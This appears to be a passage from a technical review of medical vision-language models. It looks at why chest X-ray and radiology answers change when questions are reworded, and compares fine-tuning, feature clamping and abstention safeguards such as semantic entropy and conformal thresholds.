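The Spanish set is less useful because at least one model would apparently have done much better on it without the images. The only possible answers are "yes" and "no", so an answer that changes when the image is removed must switch to the opposite one. We can therefore use the published figures to calculate how accurate each model would have been without the image. MedGemma-4B was right on 42% of the 861 questions with the X-ray, and the figures imply that it would have been right on about 98% without it.

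Always answering "yes" would have scored 81%, so the wording of the questions must reveal more than which answer is most common. For example, questions about a specific finding may nearly always concern films that show it, while general questions about "any acute abnormality" may go with normal films. On such a set, a model that ignores the image gets the best score, and a model that looks at the image but misreads it does worse.

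This also explains why most of the "Ideal" answers in the same data, which are consistent and depend on the image, were wrong: only 6% were correct for MedGemma-4B and none for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad. For the same two models, 96% and 93% of the "Dangerous" answers were correct. In one example, a fine-tuned MedGemma was asked whether a film showed infiltrates, which are patches of abnormal density in the lung. The correct answer was "yes", to which the model gave a probability of 79% without the image and 7% with it. Image reliance shows only that the image affected the answer, and the image can make the answer worse.

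Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their classes by swapping in five random images for each question. Between 78% and 97% of the "Dangerous" answers stayed the same after a swap, compared with 26% to 77% of the "Ideal" ones. But a perfect model would produce the same pattern. If a finding is rare among the replacement images, the correct answer after a swap is usually "no", so a perfect model would usually keep a "no" and change a "yes".

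More usefully, they report that on the Spanish films, the models were more confident in "Dangerous" answers than in "Fragile" ones. A hospital that forwards only confident answers could therefore filter out many that depend on the image and keep those that do not.

Testing with pairs of films solves most of these problems. For each question, a tester finds one film on which the answer is "yes" and another on which it is "no", then asks the model about each film in several wordings. The model gets credit only if it is right about both films in every wording. A model that ignores the image always scores zero, because it cannot give two different answers to the same text. A perfect model scores 100%, regardless of how it would answer without an image. The patient's history has to be the same for both films, or the model could tell them apart from the text.

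## Training and adjusting a model to answer consistently

A hospital that rents a model from a vendor can change only what it sends. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, can also alter its internal calculations or train it further. The repairs below run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

| Repair | What it needs | Models tested | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
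| Rewrite every question in a standard form | Control of the prompt | MedGemma-4B | Boston and Spain |
| Hold one internal feature at zero | Weights and a sparse autoencoder for that model | MedGemma-4B | Boston, then Spain |
| Fine-tune on pairs of rewordings | Weights and questions with known answers | MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad | Boston, then Spain (and Hanoi for MedGemma-4B) |
| Adjust the weights afresh for each case | Weights | Three general-purpose models | Everyday images only |
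| RoMed's joint training | Weights and answered questions in several wordings | Two versions of LLaVA-Med | The collections used for training |
| Direct the model to images it underuses | Control of the prompt, or weights for fine-tuning | Three models for the prompt, one for fine-tuning | Published case reports |

All these models are open and have about seven billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models.

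### Standardising the question

Sadanandan and Behzadan wrote a program that looks for one of 14 findings in a question, or a common synonym, and puts the finding into a fixed sentence. "Big heart?" becomes "Is cardiomegaly present in this chest radiograph?" They tested this alone and together with the second repair, which holds an internal feature at zero. The flip rates here count questions, not single rewordings:

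| MedGemma-4B | Boston: flip rate | Boston: accuracy | Spain: flip rate | Spain: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Feature held at zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

Standard wording alone lowered the flip rate by 21% in Boston and 17% in Spain, which is surprisingly little. At temperature zero, the model should give the same answer to two questions that the program has turned into the same sentence, so almost all the remaining flips must come from questions that the program failed to unify. It left 12% of questions unchanged because it recognised no finding in them. Even if these were single wordings scattered at random, the program would have fully converted about half of all questions with four rewordings, which should have removed about half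 of the flips. A better conversion program might therefore lower the flip rate much further.

The program would also have to preserve the question's meaning. It turns "collapsed lung" into pneumothorax, but another example in PSF-Med uses "lung collapse" as a synonym for atelectasis, in which part of the lung has lost its air. A program that mixed up the two phrases would produce a question about the wrong disease every time. The fixed sentence also leaves out detail, so a question about a large effusion on the right would become a question about any effusion.

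Like a deterministic server, a standard wording can also hide from the clinician that "yes" and "no" are nearly tied.

### Holding one feature at zero

The second repair acts on feature 3818, the pattern in MedGemma-4B's activations that often changes when a rewording reverses the answer. The earlier patching experiment needed both wordings, because it subtracted the difference between them. Clamping needs only one, because it removes the feature's whole contribution from every input:

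$$x_{\text{clamped}}=x-f_{3818}\,w_{3818}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at layer 17, $f_{3818}$ the strength of the feature and $w_{3818}$ its pattern. This adds about 12 milliseconds to a calculation that takes 624.

Clamping lowered the flip rate by 31% in Boston and 20% in Spain. In Boston, about 210 fewer of the 4,407 questions got contradictory answers, but there were also about 57 more wrong answers. Clamping worked best on the kinds of rewording that had caused the most flips. The flip rate after a change in framing fell from 28.4% to 17.6%, while the rate after a synonym swap fell from 7.2% to 5.8%.

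The effect depends on which features are clamped. Clamping a different feature of similar strength left the Boston flip rate at 15.4%, and clamping five other features that helped to predict flips together lowered it only to 14.1%. But feature 3818 is not the only one that matters. Four other features that changed strongly between wordings each lowered flips by at least 18% when clamped individually.

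Sadanandan and Behzadan did not check whether clamping shifts errors from missed findings to false alarms. It might, because in their account an active feature 3818 makes the model more inclined to answer "no". The 1.3-point loss of accuracy could be the net result of a larger rise in false alarms and a fall in missed findings, and a hospital would need to know both.

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) makes similar adjustments to models that write medical reports, including CheXOne, and chooses features by the type of clinical error they influence. The adjustments are meant to reduce errors in reports, so the paper does not show whether clamping makes those models more consistent.

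### Fine-tuning on pairs of rewordings

Clamping removes something from the model, whereas fine-tuning can teach it to treat two wordings alike. In their paper on fine-tuning, Sadanandan and Behzadan used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a small correction:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training adjusted only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, with an inner dimension $r$ of 16 and a scaling factor $\alpha$ of 32. Applying this method to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B gave 4.38 million adjustable parameters, about 0.1% of the model. The image encoder was left unchanged because feature 3818 responds to wording.

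The training set contained 500 pairs of yes-or-no questions from the Boston collection. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the original question, and $p'$ those for the rewording. The consistency loss penalises the difference between them:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}+\sum_k p'_k\ln\frac{p'_k}{p_k}\right]$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Training on this loss alone failed. The model soon answered "yes" to every question, which made all wordings agree perfectly and reduced accuracy to chance. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore added a loss for wrong answers, where $y$ is the correct answer:

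$$L_{\text{acc}}=-\ln p_y-\ln p'_y$$

Training minimises the sum of the two. Three imaginary models show why the second term is necessary:

| Chance of "yes" in the two wordings | Consistency loss | Accuracy loss if "yes" is correct | Accuracy loss if "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.66 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 99% and 99% | 0 | 0.02 | 9.21 |

A model that always answers "yes" has no consistency loss, but it pays heavily for every question whose answer is "no".

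With both terms, the flip rate on 158 Boston questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 questions to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, which could easily be chance. The model's certainty also varied less between wordings, with the average change in the margin of "yes" over "no" falling from 1.63 to 0.33.

On 250 Spanish questions, half with the finding present, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 is a whole number, so these figures may be averages over several runs. The accuracy gain is only seven or eight questions. The fall in flips is better evidence that the training carries over to another hospital, although that fall was smaller than in Boston.

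Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, adjusted the model separately for each case, without using known answers. Their method creates several versions of the input, takes the model's most common answer as the target, and makes one to four small updates to the weights to pull all the answers towards it. On reworded questions about everyday images, it raised Qwen2-VL's consistency from 65.8% to 93.6% and its accuracy from 66.7% to 72.1%. When the images appeared in different artistic styles, consistency rose from 61.7% to 99.1%, but accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.6%.

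### Five layers or all of them

Sadanandan and Behzadan also fine-tuned all 34 layers of MedGemma-4B and compared the two versions with the original on the full benchmark. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the per-paraphrase flip rate:

| | Boston | Spain | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.3%, 6.7% | 59.0%, 13.1% | 57.2%, 12.7% |
| Layers 15 to 19 fine-tuned | 89.9%, 4.2% | 82.1%, 7.5% | 74.7%, 8.5% |
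| All layers fine-tuned | 84.3%, 3.3% | 40.0%, 10.3% | 53.5%, 5.8% |

Training all layers gave the most consistent answers on the Boston data, but accuracy on the data from Spain was only 40.0%, compared with 82.1% for the five-layer version. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the all-layer version memorised text patterns from the Boston questions. That is plausible, because with the same settings it has about 30 million adjustable numbers, nearly seven times as many as the five-layer version, so it can more easily fit the peculiarities of a small training set.

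But the gap in accuracy probably overstates the difference in skill. A model that always answered "yes" would score 81% on the Spanish flip bank. If the full Spanish set is similar, a model that leaned towards "no" would do badly on it. The all-layer version made 504 errors on the flip bank, and in at least 340 of them it answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes". The five-layer version gained 23 points on the full Spanish set but only three on the balanced one, which suggests that much of its gain came from answering "yes" more often.

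The evidence for training layers 15 to 19 is also weaker than the evidence for training only a few layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan picked those layers because feature 3818 is in layer 17. When they later compared different ranges, training layers 0 to 10 reduced the change in margin by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. They suggest that early changes prevent the sensitivity from arising, while later ones correct it afterward. They compared the ranges only on Boston questions, so the results do not show which layers would work best at a new hospital.

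### RoMed's joint training

Jiang and colleagues developed a method with their RoMed dataset that changes the model more extensively. It also has two terms. The one they call consistency learning is ordinary training on the correct answer, applied to the original question and to three rewordings, one of each kind in the dataset, without comparing the model's answers with each other.

The contrastive term does the comparing, inside the model. Jiang and colleagues average the model's activations over the whole input, image included, to get one list of numbers $h$ for the original question. Training then pulls the list for each rewording, $h^+$, towards $h$ and pushes the lists for other questions, $h_j^-$, away:

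$$L_{\text{con}}=-\sum_{h^+}\ln\frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. Pushing other questions away prevents the trivial solution of giving every input the same list.

Most of the benefit seems to come from this term. These are accuracies on RoMed's reworded yes-or-no questions for the version of LLaVA-Med built on the Phi-2 language model:

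| Training | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Answers to all wordings | 65.0% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive term | 74.6% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

Showing the model more wordings hardly helped on its own, and doubling the number of rewordings in the joint training added less than one point. The gains in consistency are harder to judge, because Jiang and colleagues report an improvement of 50% but their two measures of spread fell by only about 9% to 30%. These measures also mix inconsistency with inaccuracy or exceed their possible range, so the accuracies are more reliable evidence.

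The training and test questions came from the same three collections, and GPT-4o wrote the rewordings for both. The models may therefore have learned GPT-4o's way of rewording questions, which could differ from a clinician's. Jiang and colleagues did not test the models on images from a new hospital. Their accuracy figures also can't show whether the improved answers depend more on the image or on the text.

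### Repairing a specific weakness

Chen and colleagues measured Evidence Sensitivity on their MEDSYN benchmark and found that three small models responded much less to microscope slides than to a pathologist's description of them. They therefore changed the prompt to call pathology images the gold standard and to require the model to give them "PRIMARY WEIGHT".

The models then responded slightly more to the slides, but the number of correct diagnoses out of 398 rose by only one for HuatuoGPT-Vision, three for Qwen2.5-VL and six for Lingshu. Restrepo and colleagues had likewise found that telling models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference. Such a prompt could also do harm when the slide is uninformative and the CT scan is decisive.

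Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on two sets of 3,000 examples. A general medical set raised its correct answers from 135 to 138, and a set in which half the images were from microscopy raised them from 135 to 141. The second gain is double the first, as they report, but the difference is three cases.

Leaving out the patient's history and examination had a larger effect. Lingshu answered 28 more questions correctly and HuatuoGPT-Vision 14 more, but Qwen2.5-VL gained only two. Chen and colleagues conclude that the text distracts the models from the images. The questions may add to this effect, because GPT-5 chose wrong options that were plausible given the history. Withholding the history would not be an acceptable fix in a hospital, but the result suggests that a few sentences in the prompt cannot correct a model that relies heavily on the text. Chen and colleagues measured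 accuracy in all these experiments and did not test whether the models answered more consistently.

### When training weakens the use of the image

A repair that steadies the answers can make them depend less on the image. The next table compares flip rates with the share of answers that stayed the same when the image was blank (for the first four rows) or missing (for the rest). The fine-tuning results come from the Spanish flip bank, and the last column follows from the counts that Sadanandan and Behzadan give in *Consistent but Dangerous*:

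| Repair | Flip rate, before and after | Same answer without the image, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording, Boston | 15.6%, 12.4% | 66.4%, 65.9% |
| Standard wording, Spain | 42.4%, 35.2% | 58.7%, 58.1% |
| Feature held at zero, Boston | 15.6%, 10.8% | 66.4%, 63.1% |
| Feature held at zero, Spain | 42.4%, 33.8% | 58.7%, 55.4% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | 81.7%, 43.6% | 43%, 72% |
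| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | 81.7%, 23.8% | 43%, 79% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 1.5%, 25.4% | 99%, 65% |

Clamping made the answers more consistent and slightly more dependent on the image. Substituting another patient's X-ray also changed the answer slightly more often, in 32.4% of Boston cases instead of 30.8%. Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret this as less reliance on the text. But the changes are small, and accuracy fell at the same time. If clamping only made the model more likely to answer "yes" when given a real X-ray, more of its answers would differ from those for a blank image even if it interpreted X-rays no better.

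Fine-tuning MedGemma had the opposite and a much larger effect. A model can make its answers agree by reading the image equally well under every wording, or by relying on a clue that all the wordings share, such as the name of a common finding. The consistency loss rewards both equally. The accuracy term keeps the model from giving the same answer to every question, but it can't keep the model from relying on the shared clue if the finding's name predicts the answer. *Consistent but Dangerous* mentions only the consistency loss in its description of these models, so it is unclear whether their training included the accuracy term.

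LLaVA-Rad was again an exception to the trade-off, but hardly a success. After fine-tuning on Boston data, it no longer answered "yes" to nearly every Spanish question. Its answers depended more on the film, but they became far less consistent, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 61.7%. Flips decreased on the Boston data, so a developer who checked only those results would have missed the decline.

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model use the image less, even without a consistency loss. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on 23,000 questions with images by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Its accuracy on four medical collections rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with a mismatched image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. On the collection it had trained on, accuracy rose by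 seven points with the right images and by 19 points with the wrong ones, so most of what it had learned there did not depend on having the right image.

One possible remedy is to reward image reliance directly. In July 2026, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, presented CORAL, a version of the same model trained with an extra reward:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer differs for a look-alike image}]$$

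The look-alike is the most similar image in the training pool that has a different answer. CORAL's accuracy on 400 questions was 63.3%, which Zafar and colleagues calculate as 6.7 points higher than the original model's. Some test questions may resemble the training data, since the benchmarks overlap. When the researchers cut the images into squares and shuffled the squares, 69.8% of CORAL's answers stayed the same, compared with 51.8% of the original model's. They acknowledge that this result is unfavourable.

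Zafar and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the share of questions that the model got wrong with the real image but right with the scrambled one, which fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. Part of that fall is automatic, because a question counts only if the answer changes, and CORAL's answers changed less often. The reward may be flawed, because the look-alike image's answer seems to be for the question that originally came with that image. The correct answer to the new question may therefore be the same for both images, in which case the training would reward a change that should not happen. They did not test CORAL with reworded questions.

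Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without an image, but they have not tested this. It would penalise a correct "no" whenever the model also says "no" without a film. Training on pairs of films with opposite answers, like those in the paired test, would avoid that problem. A model that ignores the films must give both the same probability $p$ of "yes", so its accuracy loss for the pair is

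$$-\ln p-\ln(1-p)\ge 2\ln 2\approx 1.39$$

A model that relies only on clues in the wording cannot reduce the loss below that limit, whereas one that reads both films correctly can bring it close to zero. Adding the consistency loss across several wordings of the question would then reward consistent answers without rewarding the model for ignoring the image.

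## Catching unstable answers during clinical use

A hospital that can't retrain its model can still check an answer before a clinician acts on it. Software can repeat the question, rephrase it or send it to a second model. If the answers disagree, the software can decline to answer and pass the case to a clinician, a step known as abstention.

### Repeating the question

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested whether agreement between repeated answers helps separate right answers from wrong ones. They used 94 multiple-choice cases from the quiz site of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Every case included ultrasound, and some also had CT, MRI or other images. On the median case, 59% of the site's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had chosen the right option. Four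 models answered each case 20 times at temperature 1 and gave a confidence rating from 0% to 100% with every answer.

Suppose a model chooses option A in 16 runs and B in four. The simplest measure is the majority share, here 80%. Han and colleagues also calculated a consistency score, which takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. It has the same form as Shyr and colleagues' internal repeatability score, but uses the entropy $H$ of the chosen options instead of the tokens:

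$$R_H=1-\frac{H}{\log_2 k}$$

With $k=5$ options, $H=-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx0.72$ bits and $\log_2 5\approx2.32$, so the score is about 0.69. If the other four runs had produced B, C, D and E once each, the majority share would still be 80%, but the score would drop to 0.52.

A third measure, the combined score, multiplies each option's share of the runs by the model's average stated confidence in it. If 12 of 20 runs give A at 80% confidence and eight give B at 90%, A wins with a score of 48 to B's 36. The weighting can also overturn a majority, since 11 runs at 60% score 33 and nine at 90% score 40.5.

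The next table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. The figures are AUROCs, which here give the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in the first answer | 0.532 | 0.719 | 0.706 | 0.597 |
| Majority share | 0.790 | 0.740 | 0.668 | 0.577 |
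| Consistency score | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Combined score | 0.826 | 0.767 | 0.676 | 0.629 |

The combined score did best for three of the four models, and for GPT-4o it was the only measure that beat chance by a statistically significant margin. It would still rank a wrong GPT-4o answer above a right one 37% of the time. For Claude, asking the model once how confident it was worked slightly better than any measure based on 20 runs.

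The combined score's lead is also uncertain. For Gemini, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.731 to 0.920, which includes the results for the majority share and the consistency score. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after the fact, on the same 94 cases, and say it needs testing on new ones.

They also checked how closely each measure matched the share of correct answers. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was off by about 44 percentage points and GPT-5's by 17. The combined score reduced these gaps to 36 and 10. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the models were overconfident and multiplying two percentages generally gives a lower number.

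### Taking the majority answer

Software could also show the clinician the most common answer across repeated runs. With 20 runs, this raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct answers from 46 of 94 to 52, the only statistically significant change. GPT-5 rose from 63 to 64 and GPT-4o from 41 to 44, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70 to 68. The baseline was a single first run, so bad luck on that run could account for part of Claude's gain.

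Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes the model's most common answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five runs is right 68% of the time, but if accuracy on the question is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. The gains on some cases therefore offset the losses on others. A vote also hides near-ties from the clinician.

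### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning, such as "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly", before measuring how widely they are spread, so differences in wording alone don't count as inconsistency. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested it on 706 questions about radiology images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times at temperature 1. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and grouped two together if each implied the other. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers, calculated with base-10 logarithms. It ranges from 0 if all 15 answers mean the same to 1.18 if all have different meanings. The researchers rejected questions that scored above a threshold, testing thresholds of 0.6 and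 0.3.

Both thresholds are too loose for yes-or-no questions. If the answers fall into only two groups, the score can never exceed $\log_{10}2\approx0.301$, so a threshold of 0.6 would accept every such question. At 0.3, a split of nine to six passes with a score of 0.292, and only a split of eight to seven fails. To catch a split of 12 to three, a hospital would need a threshold below 0.217.

A score for the whole text is less useful for radiology reports because they make many separate claims. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues) uses repeated sampling to flag individual claims for extra review.

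### Choosing which cases to refer

A stricter threshold catches more errors but sends more cases to clinicians. The accuracies that Wienholt and colleagues give for their two sets of questions make it possible to count what would have happened to the 706 answers. (Two of the combined accuracies in the paper don't match those for the separate sets, so the counts use the separate ones.)

| Model and threshold | Cases referred | Errors caught | Right answers referred | Errors missed |
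|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 207 | 171 | 36 | 170 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 372 | 262 | 110 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 80 | 71 | 9 | 248 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 207 | 161 | 46 | 158 |

The stricter threshold would have sent 372 of GPT-4o's cases to clinicians, catching 262 of the model's 341 errors and missing 79. The same threshold would have sent them far fewer of GPT-4.1's cases and missed twice as many errors, so a hospital has to set the threshold separately for each model.

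Filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the answers it still gave from 51.7% to 76.3%, but much of the gain came from dropping hard types of question. In the larger set, a quarter of the questions asked about an abnormality, and the rest asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ. With the filter set at 0.3, GPT-4o answered 305 of the 500 questions, only 11 of them about abnormalities. This change in mix alone would have raised accuracy from 59% to about 73%, even if the filter had chosen questions at random within each category. Accuracy actually reached 79%, so rejecting less reliable answers within each category added only about six of the 20 points. With GPT-4.1, the filter accepted 31 answers about abnormalities, and only three were right.

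Abstention looks more useful when the model is already accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested how well a fine-tuned LLaVA-Med sorted 1,000 brain images into three tumour types or no tumour. The software withheld an answer if the model's highest probability was below 60% or the entropy of its probabilities was above 1.0. It withheld 12 of the model's 34 wrong answers and six correct ones. Withholding 18 answers at random would have caught fewer than one error on average. But the software missed the other 22 errors, and the records don't show whether the thresholds were set on the test images, which would make the result look better than it is.

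A classifier that checks for several findings can abstain on each one separately. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) is a preprint about this approach. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on the version published in *Scientific Reports*. The system is an image classifier with a fixed list of findings, not a multimodal model that answers questions. It abstains on a finding if the entropy of its prediction is too high, using either one threshold for all findings or a separate one for each.

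Yesil reports that when the classifier left 30% of predictions to radiologists, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on films with and without the finding) rose by seven to nine points, and its balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. Together, these figures imply that balanced error fell from very roughly 27% to 19%, so many errors remained among the predictions the classifier did make. A revision from June, ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), puts the rise in balanced accuracy at four to nine points.

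### Setting the threshold with local cases

A threshold that worked in a published study may fail elsewhere. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) found that, depending on the finding, CheXagent missed 8% to 44% of positive cases on the Boston films but 89% to 100% on the Spanish ones. A hospital therefore needs to test the threshold on its own cases with known answers.

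It may need a lot of them. Suppose a hospital wants no more than 5% errors among the answers it accepts. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that 59 accepted answers would all be right is

$$0.95^{59}\approx4.8\%$$

A hospital needs 59 accepted answers without an error before it can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5%. With one error, it needs 93. If it compares 100 thresholds and keeps the best, a standard correction raises the number of error-free answers it needs from 59 to 149.

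Conformal prediction and related methods build on this kind of calculation, using labelled cases to give a guarantee about future ones without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) applied one of these methods to five open general-purpose models and three collections of medical image questions. They looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level.

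Simpler ways of setting the threshold often failed. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 led to an error rate above 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, question collection and confidence measure that had any such answers. Choosing the loosest threshold that kept errors at or below 20% on the labelled questions led to an error rate above 20% on new questions in 409 of 778 trials, compared with one of 210 for the guaranteed thresholds.

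The guarantee requires many referrals. On SLAKE, a collection of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, each of the three most accurate models could answer about half the questions with at most 20% errors when using the best existing confidence measures. Training the confidence measure further on local questions raised this share to 70% for InternVL3.5-14B. With an error limit of 10%, the best result was about 27% of questions answered, and with a limit of 5%, no threshold passed in any of 462 attempts.

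Training the confidence measure can also reduce the share of questions a model can answer when labels are scarce. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 48.7% of questions if all the labels were used to set the threshold. If half were used to train the measure, too few remained for the threshold, and the share fell to 5.1%.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that when the scanner, patient mix or style of question changes, a hospital has to label new cases and repeat the procedure. Their guarantees cover new questions about the same images, which is easier than handling new patients. GPT-5-mini graded the answers as right or wrong, and no clinician checked its grades.

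An overall guarantee can hide poor results for rare diseases. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that models combining several kinds of clinical data could assign low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, particularly for conditions with few examples. A hospital should therefore count missed errors separately for each dangerous finding.

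### Asking in other words or asking another model

Asking a question in several wordings can expose unstable answers that repeating the same wording would miss, especially at temperature zero. But if the software can read the model's token probabilities, one run may be enough. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, used the entropy of the "yes" and "no" probabilities to predict which answers would change when the question was reworded. On the Spanish "flip bank" of 861 questions, the AUROC was 0.82 for a MedGemma-4B fine-tuned for consistency and about the same for a fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad.

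If the software referred the most uncertain fifth of the questions, about 172, the error rate fell from 8.6% across all questions to 3.3% among the rest. Those referrals caught roughly 51 of the 74 errors. The share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. But most answers in this set can be guessed from the wording of the questions, so some of the confident, correct answers may depend little on the film.

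Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two approaches. Averaging a model's confidence over the original question and ten rewordings separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the entropy of a single answer on all three collections (0.634 against 0.658 on SLAKE). For a yes-or-no question, it therefore makes sense to use the probabilities if the vendor provides them, and otherwise to ask the question in several wordings.

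A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and model B on 15%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 22% of cases. If those cases are referred for review, about 2% of the remaining answers are wrong. If B instead makes all of A's errors and a few more, they disagree on only 5% of cases, and the comparison catches none of A's errors.

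*Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) uses disagreement between two models as the signal to call in an expert. The cases that both models got wrong were typically difficult ones with several findings at once, which are also cases where a clinician could most use a warning.

Voting among several models forces a choice between missing more findings and inventing more. *HalluCXR* (2026) combined six models on chest X-rays. When a finding counted only if at least three models reported it, the vote missed 53% of the findings that were present. Giving more weight to models with more accurate confidence lowered this to 36%, but every method that missed fewer findings also invented more. Gemini 3 Flash had almost 40% of the weight, so the weighted vote depended heavily on one model.

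In the same study, picking a model with the right answer for each film, whenever there was one, would have given an almost perfect score. The six models were therefore rarely all wrong on the same film, and referring every film they disagreed on would have caught nearly all the errors. But because the models varied widely in quality, that might have meant referring most of the films.

Averaging several copies of a model can even do worse than using one copy. When Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged five separately trained copies of MedGemma, the combined model could answer only 23.8% of the Spanish questions while keeping errors to at most 5%, compared with 88.5% for one copy. The five copies ranged in accuracy from 52% to 92%, and the weak ones made the combined answers worse.

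### Errors that recur on every run

Repeated sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in text-only models answering general knowledge questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were 0.36 to 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. This largely follows from the definition, since an answer whose meaning never varies has a semantic entropy of zero.

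Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones. Newer medical models may therefore still need a safeguard that does not rely on comparing repeated answers. None of the safeguard studies covered here tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

In the chest X-ray audit, MedGemma did not report a single finding as present in 21,862 judgments on the Spanish films. Repeating the questions would presumably have produced near-perfect agreement, even though the model missed every positive case. One possible cause is a fault in converting the images. The Spanish films are 16-bit files, and in the entropy study Sadanandan and Behzadan adjusted their brightness range before converting them. The original MedGemma-4B answered 78.7% of the flip-bank questions correctly in that study, compared with 42% in *Consistent but Dangerous*.

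A second model could catch many of these errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Two models are more likely to make the same error if something in the input misleads them both. When Restrepo and colleagues paired films with contradictory text, GPT-5 was right on 18% of them and Gemini 3 Pro on 17%. Both were therefore wrong on at least 65% of the films, and comparing their answers would not have revealed those errors because the question was yes-or-no.

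A model that takes its answer from the text alone will repeat it confidently whatever the scan shows. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the images for 5,000 questions with unrelated everyday photographs. The answers that stayed the same were less accurate, but none of the trained confidence measures was lower for them. Asking the model whether its answer was true lowered its confidence by only 1.4 percentage points.

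Liao (2025) addresses this weakness by comparing how much the answers vary for the original image with how much they vary for a distorted version. A hospital could also run the text-only test on high-risk questions. An unchanged answer would be a reason for caution, but it would not prove that the model ignored the scan.

### Cost, delay and workload

These checks multiply the cost of each answer. Han and colleagues recorded the average time and tokens per case:

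| Model | Time for one run | Total time for 20 runs | Tokens for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 87,000 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29 seconds | 13 minutes | 110,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 seconds | 18 minutes | 178,000 |
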